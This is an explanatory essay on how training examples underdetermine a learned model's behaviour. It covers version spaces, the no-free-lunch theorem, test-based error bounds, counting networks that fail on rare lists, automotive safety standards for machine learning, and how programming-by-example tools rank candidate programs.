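# Incomplete specification in learned models: why networks trained on examples fail on unseen and crafted inputs

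## What a specification is, and what a finite set of examples leaves open

A specification states which outputs are acceptable for every input a system may receive. Engineers write one for a braking system or a payroll program and judge the finished product against it. Developers usually don't write one for a neural network, the kind of software behind current image recognition and language models. Instead, they collect examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs match. The examples cover a finite number of inputs, but the network also produces outputs for all other inputs, and something besides the examples determines those outputs.

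Networks trained on examples often do very well on inputs that resemble those examples, but fail on inputs from a new setting or inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. One explanation is that the specification is incomplete. How much this explains depends on exactly what a set of examples determines, and much of that can be worked out by counting.

### Specifications, programs and models

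X is the set of all inputs a system may receive, and Y is the set of possible outputs. A function f assigns one output f(x) to each input x. A specification is a relation R between inputs and outputs, and f satisfies it when R(x, f(x)) holds for every x in X. A short specification can cover infinitely many inputs. For a routine that sorts lists of numbers, R(x, y) holds when y contains the same numbers as x, with the same repetitions, in ascending order.

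A relation can accept several outputs for the same input. For example, a specification for square roots might accept any y whose square lies within 0.001 of x, deliberately leaving the programmer free to return whichever such y is easiest to compute. An incomplete specification, by contrast, does not define which outputs are acceptable for some inputs. This becomes a problem when someone cares about the output for one of those inputs.

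A program is a list of instructions that a computer can carry out, and it computes a function that maps inputs to outputs. In machine learning, a model is a program with a fixed form and adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. Singh and Kohli (2017), in *AP: Artificial Programming*, describe machine learning as a search for programs. Linear regression searches among programs that consist of one linear expression, decision-tree learning among nested if-then conditions, and neural-network training among sequences of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. In each case, a set of examples serves as the specification.

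That set is the training set, a finite collection of pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m). It amounts to m constraints, f(x_i) = y_i. As a relation, it accepts only y_i on the input x_i, and on every other input it accepts anything at all. So on paper a training set looks exactly like the work of somebody who does not mind what happens elsewhere. The people who collect labelled X-rays do mind. (Real training often fits its examples only approximately, and real data sometimes pair one input with two different labels. Neither complication settles anything about the other inputs.)

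A held-out test checks how a model does on inputs it was not fitted to. Developers keep some examples from the same source as the training data out of training and count the model's errors on them.

### Counting the functions that remain

A function that takes four bits as input and outputs yes or no has 2^4 = 16 possible inputs. Either output can go with each input, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions. Each example on a new input fixes the output for that input and rules out half of the remaining functions. After twelve such examples, 2^4 = 16 functions remain, one for each way of filling in the four missing outputs. On each of the four unseen inputs, eight of the remaining functions output yes and eight output no.

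Suppose the twelve examples are the inputs that begin with 00, 01 or 10, and the developer intends the rule "yes when exactly one of the first two bits is 1". The rule "yes when at least one of the first two bits is 1" also fits every example.

| Inputs beginning with | Label in the training set | "Exactly one" | "At least one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | no | no |
| 01 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes |
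| 11 | none | no | yes |

The two rules disagree on all four unseen inputs. The other fourteen functions output yes on some of the four and no on the rest.

More examples reduce the number of candidate functions, but the remaining candidates still split evenly on every unseen input. With four-bit inputs, fifteen examples leave two functions, which disagree on the sixteenth input. In general, m examples on different inputs of d bits leave 2^(2^d − m) functions. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a million examples still leave 2^48,576 functions. Realistic inputs have too many possible values for examples to cover them all. A pure black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which makes about 10^236 possible images, and labelling sixty thousand of them barely reduces the exponent 2^d − m.

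Nearly all of these functions are absurd, since their outputs change without pattern from one image to the next. But they all fit the examples, so the examples give no reason to reject them.

### Version spaces and inductive bias

The version space is the set of all functions h, in the collection H under consideration, that agree with every example, meaning that h(x_i) = y_i for all i. In the count above, H contained every function, and the version space had sixteen members.

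The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used this picture in 1980 to argue that a learner without bias cannot generalise at all. Such a learner considers every function and rules out only those that disagree with the examples. For any unseen input x, each function in the version space has a twin that gives the opposite output on x and the same output everywhere else, so the twin fits the examples too. Half of the version space therefore outputs yes on x and half outputs no, and neither unanimity nor a majority can settle the output. The learner can only repeat the labels it has already seen. To go further, it needs what Mitchell called bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of research on selecting biases, quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. This is now usually called inductive bias, and even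 a learner that outputs no on every unseen input has one.

A bias can be a restriction on H. Suppose we restrict H to functions in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from yes to no. On four bits there are 168 of these. The examples include 0100 with the output yes, so 1100 must also have the output yes, and the same reasoning fixes the other three unseen inputs. The only function left is "at least one of the first two bits is 1". Now suppose we instead restrict H to functions that output yes when the number of 1s in some chosen set of positions is odd. There are 16 of these, one for each set of positions, and the only one that fits the twelve examples is "exactly one of the first two bits is 1". Each restriction leaves a single function that fits the same examples, but the two functions give opposite outputs on every unseen input.

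A bias can also favor some functions over others without excluding any. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with polynomials. Textbooks advise fitting a low-degree polynomial when data are scarce and a high-degree one when they are plentiful. The paper instead uses a high-degree polynomial in both cases, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the square of its degree. This did at least about as well as the low-degree polynomial on small samples and as the high-degree polynomial without the penalty on large ones. Tools that write programs from examples similarly rank the candidates that fit. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, also favors some functions over others, though nobody specified which.

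### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even if every learner needs a bias, no bias is better than all others on every problem. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) presents the result now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Here, a learning algorithm is any rule that turns a training set into a function. The inputs form a finite set, the outputs are yes or no, and the score counts wrong outputs. If every possible target function has the same weight, every learning algorithm has an average error of one half on inputs outside the training set.

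The four-bit table shows why. Whichever of the sixteen remaining functions an algorithm returns, one of the sixteen possible targets agrees with it on all four unseen inputs, four differ from it on one input, six on two, four on three and one on all four. Averaged over the sixteen targets, the function makes two errors on the four unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) do the same count in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* with eight inputs, six of them seen. One possible target agrees with the returned function on both unseen inputs, two differ from it on one and one differs on both.

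Wolpert compares cross-validation, which chooses among algorithms by hiding parts of the training set in turn and keeping the algorithm that predicts the hidden parts best, with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that predicts them worst. Averaged over all targets, the two do equally well. This result depends on how predictions are scored. An abstract that Wolpert circulated in 1995 noted that under squared error, some algorithms have an advantage before any data arrive. For instance, a guess near the middle of the range of outputs is closer on average to a random target than a guess at one end.

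The result that all algorithms tie depends on giving every problem equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics, observe that this amounts to assuming that the label of the next unseen input is a fair coin toss, however many examples a learner has seen. Learning is then impossible by assumption, so the tie is unsurprising. Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats his reply that he never claimed the world was like that and uses the uniform weighting as a tool. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets, and that pointing out that this distribution is not uniform does not show that it favours one's own algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since Wolpert has given no reason for weighting problems in any particular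 way. They keep a weaker statement that needs no weights, that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This still implies that bias is unavoidable, but not that all biases are equally good.

Goldblum and colleagues respond to Wolpert's demand with evidence about which kinds of data the real distribution favors. They measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data. Very few strings have short programs. The chance that a uniformly random string can be compressed by 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 524,288. If real labels came from the theorem's uniform distribution, they would be hard to compress too.

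To test this, Goldblum and colleagues turned trained networks into compressors. If a network gives probability p to the correct label, a coding scheme can store that label in about −log2 p bits, so confident correct predictions produce short files. They then added the bits needed to describe the network itself. On most of a set of tabular data sets, and on two standard collections of small photographs, the total was well below the size of the raw labels. This rules out uniformly random labels with very high confidence. In another experiment, they arranged rows of tabular data about airline delays or clicks on advertisements as images, and trained small networks of a type designed for pictures. The networks predicted well although the "images" had no spatial structure. These results suggest that real tasks tend to follow simple rules, and that networks tend to learn such rules.

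This seems to be a good answer to the sceptical reading of the theorem, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the two rules in the table, because both are simple. A general preference for short descriptions removes the patternless functions from the version space but can still leave several orderly ones that differ on inputs nobody has labelled. In setting the scope of their reply, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between tasks on which a learner generalises poorly and inputs on which a model fails, whether out-of-distribution (from a different source than the training set) or adversarial (crafted to cause an error).

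### What statistics does guarantee

Learning theory also has positive results that hold for any target function. They avoid the tie by measuring error differently. The count above treated every input alike, whereas these results assume that inputs are drawn independently from a probability distribution D, and define a model's error as the probability that it gives a wrong output on the next input from D.

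One such result concerns a finite class H chosen before the data arrive. Assume that H contains the true function. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m examples, every function in H that fits all of them has error at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |H| is the number of functions in the class and ln the natural logarithm. The proof is short. A function with error greater than ε gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Set this equal to δ and solve for ε.

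For the 168 functions of the earlier restriction, with a thousand examples and δ = 0.05, ln 168 is about 5.1 and ln 20 about 3.0, so the limit is 0.8%. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, which is why the bound remains useful for quite rich classes. For example, the class of programs up to 1,000 bits long needs roughly 70,000 examples for a limit of 1%.

If the class of functions is unrestricted, the bound leads to much the same conclusion as Mitchell's argument. For all functions on d bits, ln|H| is about 0.69 × 2^d, so a useful limit on error requires many times more examples than there are inputs. On 20-bit inputs, a 1% limit requires about 73 million examples, or about seventy per input. For a network with ten million 32-bit weights, the same limit would require about 22 billion examples. Goldblum and colleagues use a refinement in which the limit for each function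 depends on the length of its own description instead of the size of the whole class. For their image networks applied to tabular data, the resulting limits account for most of the measured performance.

The error bound from a held-out test doesn't depend on the size of the class, because the model is already fixed when it is tested. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test example as the toss of a biased coin. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. Zero errors in n tests therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, a result known as the rule of three. A thousand tests without an error give a limit of about 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million such tests.

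When there are errors, the same reasoning gives an interval for the true error rate. If a weather predictor is wrong on 38 days out of 100, its true error rate is between 30% and 47%, with 90% confidence. Langford warns against the common shortcut of using the average plus or minus two standard deviations. After a test with no errors, this gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

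The rule requires that nobody chose the model with knowledge of the test examples. Choosing among several models on one test set weakens the guarantee, though less than one might fear. For a choice among 100 million models on 20,000 examples, Goldblum and colleagues put the gap between measured and true error below 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. (Their formula in fact gives about 2.4.)

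The usual error bounds are compatible with a theorem that no algorithm beats a coin toss on unseen inputs, partly because the two concern different quantities. Wolpert points out that the bounds count errors over all inputs, including those in the training set, and that they hold the target function fixed while averaging over possible training sets. Turning them into statements about the unseen inputs alone, given the actual training set, requires an assumption about which targets are likely. A held-out test on fresh inputs supplies evidence about which targets are likely. If all targets were equally likely, a model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting twenty fresh inputs right, yet working models get through thousands with few errors. Somebody who still considered all targets equally likely would have to attribute this to luck and expect the next output to be wrong half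 the time.

No test can verify the source of the examples. Langford's results all depend on the examples being drawn independently from one distribution, which he describes as the "only unverifiable assumption."

The guarantee limits the average error rate but doesn't ensure that the model is right on any particular input. Suppose inputs beginning with 11 occur once in a thousand, and the developer wants the rule "exactly one" but the model has learned "at least one". The model is wrong on every such input, yet its error rate is 0.1%. A held-out test of a thousand examples will contain no such input about 37% of the time. The developer then sees no errors and correctly reports that the error rate is at most 0.3%.

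The guarantee also doesn't carry over to another source. If no input is more than c times as common in the new source as in the old one, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of c. With c = 100, a limit of 0.3% becomes 30%. If the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no limit carries over. Suppose the old source never produces inputs beginning with 11. Then both rules in the table have an error rate of zero on it, and both will pass a held-out test of any size. On a source that produces only inputs beginning with 11, one rule is always right and the other is always wrong.

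Someone who looks for failures on purpose needs only one failing input. A specification has to hold for every x, and a model with a small error rate can still violate it on a vast number of inputs. If all 10^236 of the black-and-white images were equally likely, a model with an error rate of one in a million would be wrong on 10^230 of them.

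## Hand-written and learned programs compared

### One task, written and learned

Consider a program that receives a list and gives, for each position, the number of times the value there occurs in the whole list. For [1, 5, 1, 2] the correct output is [2, 1, 2, 1], because 1 occurs twice and the other values once. In the programming language Python, a person might write it like this:

```
def histogram(values):
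    answers = []
    for v in values:
        answers.append(values.count(v))
    return answers
```

The loop takes each value v in turn, counts its occurrences and adds the count to the answers. Even if the programmer tried it on only three lists, a reader can tell without running it that the program will handle seven copies of 4, or seven hundred, because nothing in these lines depends on which values occur or how long the list is.

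In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained Transformer Programs to do the same task. Transformer Programs are a restricted version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The restrictions allow a trained network to be converted into Python code that people can read and run. The inputs were lists of one to seven values, each one of six symbols. One of the resulting programs was fully correct on every list in a random test sample. Lee and colleagues then used a solver, a tool that searches for inputs on which a logical statement is false, and found that the program got a list of seven copies of 4 wrong. The correct answer is seven at every position, and the program returned six.

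The error can be traced because the code is readable. When the input value is 4, one branch of the program marks every position that holds a 4, and the next step adds up the marks. On the failing list the sum is seven, which is correct. But a Transformer Program then multiplies its intermediate results by learned weights, adds them up into a score for each available answer, and returns the answer with the highest score. The available answers are the ones that occurred in the training data, which went from one to six, so the program could not return seven.

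Only about one in 46,656 random lists of seven values from six symbols consists of a single repeated symbol, and the default training run used about 20,000 lists. Lee and colleagues showed that a network of this form can count correctly by writing a program by hand under the same restrictions. Their program needed one layer, while the trained network had four. A careless programmer could also reproduce the fault in ordinary code, for instance by looking up each count in a table with only six entries.

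The task has only 335,922 possible lists, and Lee and colleagues ran a separately trained network of the same size on all of them. It failed on all six lists with seven equal values and on 36 of the 216 lists in which the most frequent symbol occurs six times, for a total of 42 failures. This network could answer six, so a missing label can explain at most the six failures on lists with seven equal values. Lists with six equal values are also rare, and the network probably saw too few of them to set its scoring weights well.

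A test on 1,000 lists drawn uniformly from the 335,922 would miss all 42 failures about 88% of the time, since (1 − 42/335,922)^1000 ≈ 0.88. A tester would need about 24,000 lists for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. These figures are consistent with the guarantee from a held-out test, since the true error rate of 0.0125% is well below the 0.3% limit that 1,000 faultless tests would give. Yet the failures include a case that many people would try first if asked to break a counting program.

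Lee and colleagues then changed the training data. In 45% of cases, their generator built a list with a large count instead of a purely random one, and most of these lists consisted of a single repeated value. They retrained the whole network from five random starting points, and all five versions answered correctly on all 335,922 lists of up to seven values. None of the five can output eight, because eight is not among their labels.

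Lee and colleagues needed a definition of the task from outside the training data to call the answer "six" wrong. The examples alone gave no more reason to reject "six" than any other answer.

### Why safety standards presuppose a specification

Car makers face this problem where errors can kill people. ISO 26262, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011, covers failures of electronics and software in road vehicles. Under this standard, engineers first list hazards, such as a car following another too closely. They set a safety goal for each hazard and refine the goals step by step into requirements for the software, checking each new description against the one before it. They then test the code against the same descriptions in reverse order, from the smallest unit up to the whole vehicle. The result is a safety case, a written argument that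 connects what the software does to the hazards it is meant to prevent.

In 2012, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, argued that engineers who start from a collection of examples cannot turn a safety goal into requirements whose correct implementation would ensure that the goal is met. Engineers who design anti-lock brakes have physical models of how a car moves, and these are complete enough for a full technical specification. Engineers who design a system that watches the road through a camera start instead from labelled recordings. Even thousands of hours of recordings cover a very small part of all possible driving situations, and they specify nothing for images outside the collection. The engineers can test that each artificial neuron performs its calculation properly, but this doesn't show whether the car will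 brake for the right objects. Their only criterion for a correct program at the software level is that it handles the examples.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) go through the standard's software requirements and assess which make sense for a trained model. They argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it doesn't define the correct output for most inputs and may not even be representative of them. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare, and the inputs on the road may drift away from it over the years. The training process cannot count as verification either, because training optimizes for agreement with the examples, and that agreement is weak evidence about anything else.

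Salay and Czarnecki also estimate how much of ISO 26262 remains usable for learned programs. The standard lists methods of verification, such as inspections, walkthroughs and formal proofs, and methods of testing. At each of its four levels of risk, it may recommend or highly recommend a method. Salay and Czarnecki give a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2. For each level, they calculate the usable methods' share of the total weight, then average the four shares.

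| Condition | Share of verification methods left | Share of testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can't be used. Without interpretability, three quarters of the verification methods can't be used, but testing is hardly affected because most tests need only inputs and outputs. A neural network that recognises pedestrians lacks both, a combination the table doesn't include. Any method used on such a network has to work under both conditions, so the usable share is at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

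These scores measure how many recommended methods remain, not how many faults would go undetected. Some methods are also lost because of how the standard is written. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an earlier assessment, found that about 40% of the techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning. One of these, a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes, helps people read code. It has no counterpart in a network, so its absence makes the network no more dangerous. Salay and colleagues note that the list favors languages such as C and Java, and suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. This would reduce how much an unreadable implementation affects the scores. It would help less with a missing specification, because the methods lost in that case need a statement of what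 the software should do, whatever the language.

### Whether perception can be specified

Salay and Czarnecki try to write the missing specification for pedestrians, but their conditions leave most of the difficult cases undecided. An object that is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one whose head is hidden behind something. A pedestrian is also almost certainly less than eight feet tall. This condition helps exclude taller objects, but a litter bin meets it too.

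The conditions have another weakness, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The conditions define "pedestrian" using "leg", "torso" and "head", but a camera supplies only an array of pixels, and nobody has a complete definition of a leg in terms of pixels either. Sorting is easy to specify because its specification refers to numbers and their order, and the program receives numbers. For pedestrians, each definition uses words that need defining in turn. Salay and Czarnecki also cite psychological research suggesting that people learn such categories partly from examples and that rules alone don't capture them.

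Spanfelner and colleagues made the point earlier and more generally. In their view, engineers cannot describe all existing objects and their classes, so they can only identify some distinguishing features and supply samples. Salay and colleagues go a little further and suggest that functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable".

People agree about whether a pedestrian is in view in nearly all street photographs, so most images have an acceptable answer. One could even write "answer yes when competent observers would see a pedestrian" as a specification of sorts. But nobody has a specification that a machine can evaluate, or that an engineer can reason from, without asking people about each image. Developers can therefore check only the images that people have labeled. For some images, observers would disagree or need more information. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a mannequin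 in a shop window, which looks like a person and can be recognized as a mannequin only from its surroundings.

The claim also depends on which requirement the engineers choose. According to Salay and Czarnecki, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is hard to specify completely, but "detect all obstacles within 10 meters" is not, and a conventional program with radar or laser sensors can fulfil it. Since pedestrians are obstacles, the second requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that can no longer avoid a collision and must choose between hitting a person and hitting a box. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers first assess whether a written program could meet a safety requirement acceptably, and train a model only if it could not, which would rule out training a network to count symbols in a list.

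A partial specification may still be possible when a complete one is not. For example, a network that classifies something as a pedestrian should still do so when the content of the image moves one pixel to the right. This requirement applies to every image, including unlabelled ones, although it doesn't define a pedestrian. Researchers have proved some statements of this general kind about particular networks. Salay and Czarnecki propose that, instead of a complete specification, the standard should require the strongest partial specification that developers can find and a separate specification of what the data set must contain.

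### What later standards ask for

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) compares ISO 26262 with a later standard, ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example because the software misjudges a scene. The later standard treats a trained model as a black box. Developers search for unsafe situations they don't yet know about, and reduce both these and the known ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. This allows for models with an error rate, but it doesn't supply the missing specification. The paper lists design specification as one of five remaining gaps, because what a model learned may differ from what its designers wanted.

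ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses AI components directly. In its introduction, ISO states that it cannot give detailed requirements that would secure an acceptably low risk, because the applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. This is a more modest claim than that of Salay and colleagues, since it leaves open whether somebody could write a complete specification for a particular component. ISO asks each project to make its own argument that the AI parts of the vehicle are safe, and offers principles for doing so.

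The document contains clauses on deriving safety requirements for AI, defining the range of inputs more precisely, and developing requirements for data sets. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the recommended sources for the safety requirements include weaknesses found while the system is in operation, so developers should expect the list of requirements to be incomplete when the car goes on sale. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement, and lists completeness as a property data sets should have. A team could, for instance, require pictures of wheelchair users at night. Specifying the examples helps, but it doesn't specify what the network will do with inputs that fall between them.

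*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the focus of safety work has shifted from implementation to data and tools. It also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. The paper argues that nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person. Developers may therefore start without even a statistical target, which is much weaker than a specification of the correct output for every image.

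### Failures of written and verified software

Most hand-written software has no complete specification either, so comparing real networks with ideal programs may seem unfair. Developers judge their software largely by running tests, much as others judge code that a machine has generated to pass a set of tests. Hand-written programs also fail on odd inputs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random characters to nearly ninety standard Unix tools, a method now called fuzzing. On each version of Unix they tested, between a quarter and a third of the tools crashed or stopped responding. A common cause was code that read or wrote past the end of an array.

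Written programs also fail on crafted inputs. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message, which the other would send back. The sender also stated the message's length, and the code did not check this against the actual length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Ordinary users never sent such messages, so the fault remained in released versions for about two years. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security.

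A complete specification doesn't prevent failure either if it is the wrong one. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. The engineers of an airbag had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. A car hit a pothole that produced the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and caused an accident. The specification covered the pothole, and the software did what the specification required. But the goal was to protect people in a crash, and the engineers had replaced "crash" with something a sensor could measure. Their rule resembles a learned shortcut, a rule that works on the usual inputs but isn't the intended one, except that people chose it and wrote it down.

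A program with a good specification and a formal proof can still fail where the proof does not apply or the specification is incomplete. CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, and it has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the source code does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the other compilers, many of them in the stages that make code run faster. They found none in those stages of CompCert, which the proof covers. They did find mistranslations in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover at the time. They also found that the formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number within an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions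 that the processor does not have.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results for three verified systems, each designed to keep several computers in agreement. It describes 16 bugs, which were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system, in the specifications, and in the tools that did the verifying. None was in the verified protocols. A proof leaves room for errors in whatever it assumes, but these results also support the use of written specifications. Where the proofs applied, people who searched hard for errors found none or almost none, and they could have used the proofs' assumptions to identify the places where they did find errors.

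### The differences that remain

A machine runs hand-written and learned programs in much the same way, by carrying out instructions on data. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, therefore looks for the difference in how people construct, try to understand and verify them. He accepts that a large hand-written program can be very hard to understand, but people wrote each of its lines, so it should be possible to find somebody who knows, or once knew, what a given line is for. Explaining a single weight in a network this way would require going back through the entire training process.

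This matters most for inputs that nobody considered. A trained network is often right on such inputs. The network that failed on 42 lists was right on the other 335,880, most of which it had never seen, but its developers had no stated rule from which to predict which lists it would get wrong. By contrast, the published description of the protocol behind Heartbleed requires the receiver to discard a message whose stated length is too large. A reader who compared the code with that rule could have found the fault without any example of an attack. Anyone who read even the bad rule for the airbag could ask what else produces that much acceleration. That question would have been less obvious from a collection of labelled crashes.

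Hand-written and learned programs are also repaired differently. The programmers of OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed by adding a few lines that compare the stated length with the actual one. Lee and colleagues could locate the fault in their counting program almost as precisely, because they had readable code, but they repaired it by retraining the whole network. This worked well for counting but gave worse results on networks that sort lists. With ordinary training data, five such networks failed on an average of 11 lists out of 19,530. After retraining with more repeated values, all five correctly sorted the lists of six identical values that had prompted the change, but the average number of failures rose to 47.8. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repeated difficult examples displaced more varied ones in the training set. After about thirty exploratory runs with different mixtures, they obtained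 a single sorting network without failures.

In some cases there may be no faulty line to find. Another task Lee and colleagues used was to list the values in order of frequency, so that [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] gives [4, 3, 1]. The learned program returned [4, 4, 1]. For the second position, it had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 (15.894 against 15.797). The count lowered the score of 3 by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445, so the program chose 4. Each step did what the code specified, and the error came from the balance between weights. Somebody could change the weight by hand, but this would also change the scores for other lists. Lee and colleagues instead trained a larger network on more data with more ties between values. On the same list it returned [4, 1, 1], again because a correct count gave a wrong answer the highest score. Both programs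 are over 2,000 lines long.

Changes to written software also break things elsewhere, which is why developers repeat old tests after each change. But they can compare the two versions line by line and see what has stayed the same. Salay and colleagues point out that even a slightly different training set can lead to a network with an entirely different internal structure. An earlier safety assessment of that network may then be of little use for the new one. (The experiments on counting and sorting concern very small networks of an unusual kind, and they don't show how often retraining a large network causes new failures.)

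Whether a program has a specification to check it against depends more on the task than on whether the program was written by hand or learned. Counting has a short and complete specification, so Lee and colleagues could check their five retrained networks on every permitted list. Within that range, the evidence that these networks are correct is better than for most hand-written software. Pedestrian detection has no complete specification, so even a hand-written detector would have to be judged on labelled photographs. In practice, missing specifications and trained models tend to occur together because, as Salay and Czarnecki note, the difficulty of specifying perception is one reason developers turned to training. This makes it hard to tell from failures in the field how much is due to learning from examples and how much to the difficulty of the tasks.

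## How programming by example chooses among programs that fit

Programming by example automatically constructs a program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. The best-known tool is Flash Fill, which Microsoft has included in Excel since 2013. A user types "Lovelace, Ada" next to "Ada Lovelace", and Flash Fill writes a small program that rearranges the other names in the column in the same way. Most of its tasks are easy to specify, so when it returns the wrong program, it's usually because it had too few examples, not because the task was difficult. Since many programs fit one or two examples, the people who build such tools have to decide explicitly which one to return.

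### A small language and a search

Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples*, describe the parts of such a tool, called a synthesizer. The first is a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task. Their example is a simplified version of Flash Fill's language with three operations on text. `conststr` returns a fixed string, `substr` copies the part of the input between two positions, and `concat` joins strings. A position can be a number or a description, such as the first place where a letter is followed by a space. A program can turn "xinyu feng" into "xinyu" by copying everything from the start of the input to the first space.

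The language restricts the class of functions, which is an inductive bias, but many programs still fit this one example. The first letter of "xinyu" can come from the input or from a constant. Each of the other four letters can continue the current piece, start a new piece copied from the input, or start a new constant. This makes 2 × 3^4 = 162 programs, before counting the different ways to describe each position.

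To find programs that fit, the synthesizer could list all programs from the shortest up and test each one, but the number of possible constants makes this too slow for larger languages. Gulwani and Jain therefore also search backwards from the output. Suppose the input is "evan" and the output is "evan@cs.colorado.edu". If the program's last step is `concat`, its two parts must produce the beginning and end of the output, so the synthesizer tries each place to split it. If it splits after "evan", the first part is the whole input. The second part does not occur in the input, so the simplest way to produce it is a constant. The synthesizer can reverse other operations similarly, which breaks one problem into smaller ones.

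Most of these attempts fail, so Gulwani and Jain trained a neural network to predict which kind of step to try. They used 300 tasks from real customers for training and 75 for testing. The network's first choice was correct 92% of the time. When they followed its choice only where one option clearly scored highest, accuracy rose to 99%, but the synthesizer had to try every option in about half the cases. Even so, the synthesizer ran up to eight times faster on many difficult tasks. Skipping an option discards every program that begins with it, including programs that fit the examples, so the shortcut can change which program the user gets.

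### Ranking the programs that fit

Gulwani and Jain give the example of a user who wants to extract the year from each row of a column. The first row is "Missing page numbers, 1993", and the user types 1993. "Extract the last number" and "extract the first number" both fit this row, since it contains only one number. On the row "64-67, 1995", the first program returns 1995 and the second returns 64.

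The two programs are equally long and almost identical in structure, so their code gives no reason to prefer either. But the synthesizer can also run both on the rows that have no typed outputs. "Last number" returns 1993, 1995 and other four-digit numbers that look like years, while "first number" returns a mixture, so a ranking that rewards similar outputs favors "last number". The unlabelled rows don't rule out either program. They help only because the designers assumed that entries in a column usually resemble each other, and if a user wanted the first number in each row, the synthesizer would choose the wrong program.

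Synthesizers also rank programs by structure, for example by preferring short programs and programs with few constants. Gulwani and Jain found that no single preference worked well enough and trained a ranking instead. For each of about 75 customer tasks, they generated 1,000 programs from the first example. They labelled a program correct if it gave the right output on all the task's other inputs. Each program P then received a score

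θ_1·φ_1(P) + … + θ_d·φ_d(P),

where φ_j(P) measures some feature of the program, such as its length, and θ_j is the weight of that feature. Training set the weights so that correct programs tended to score higher than incorrect ones.

They compared this ranking with a random choice and with choosing the program that used the fewest operations, on about 300 other tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the top-ranked program was correct.

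| Ranking | One example | Two examples | Three examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking | 69.2% | 91.4% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Shortest program | 2.4% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| Random choice | 14.2% | 53.7% | 77.0% | 86.6% |

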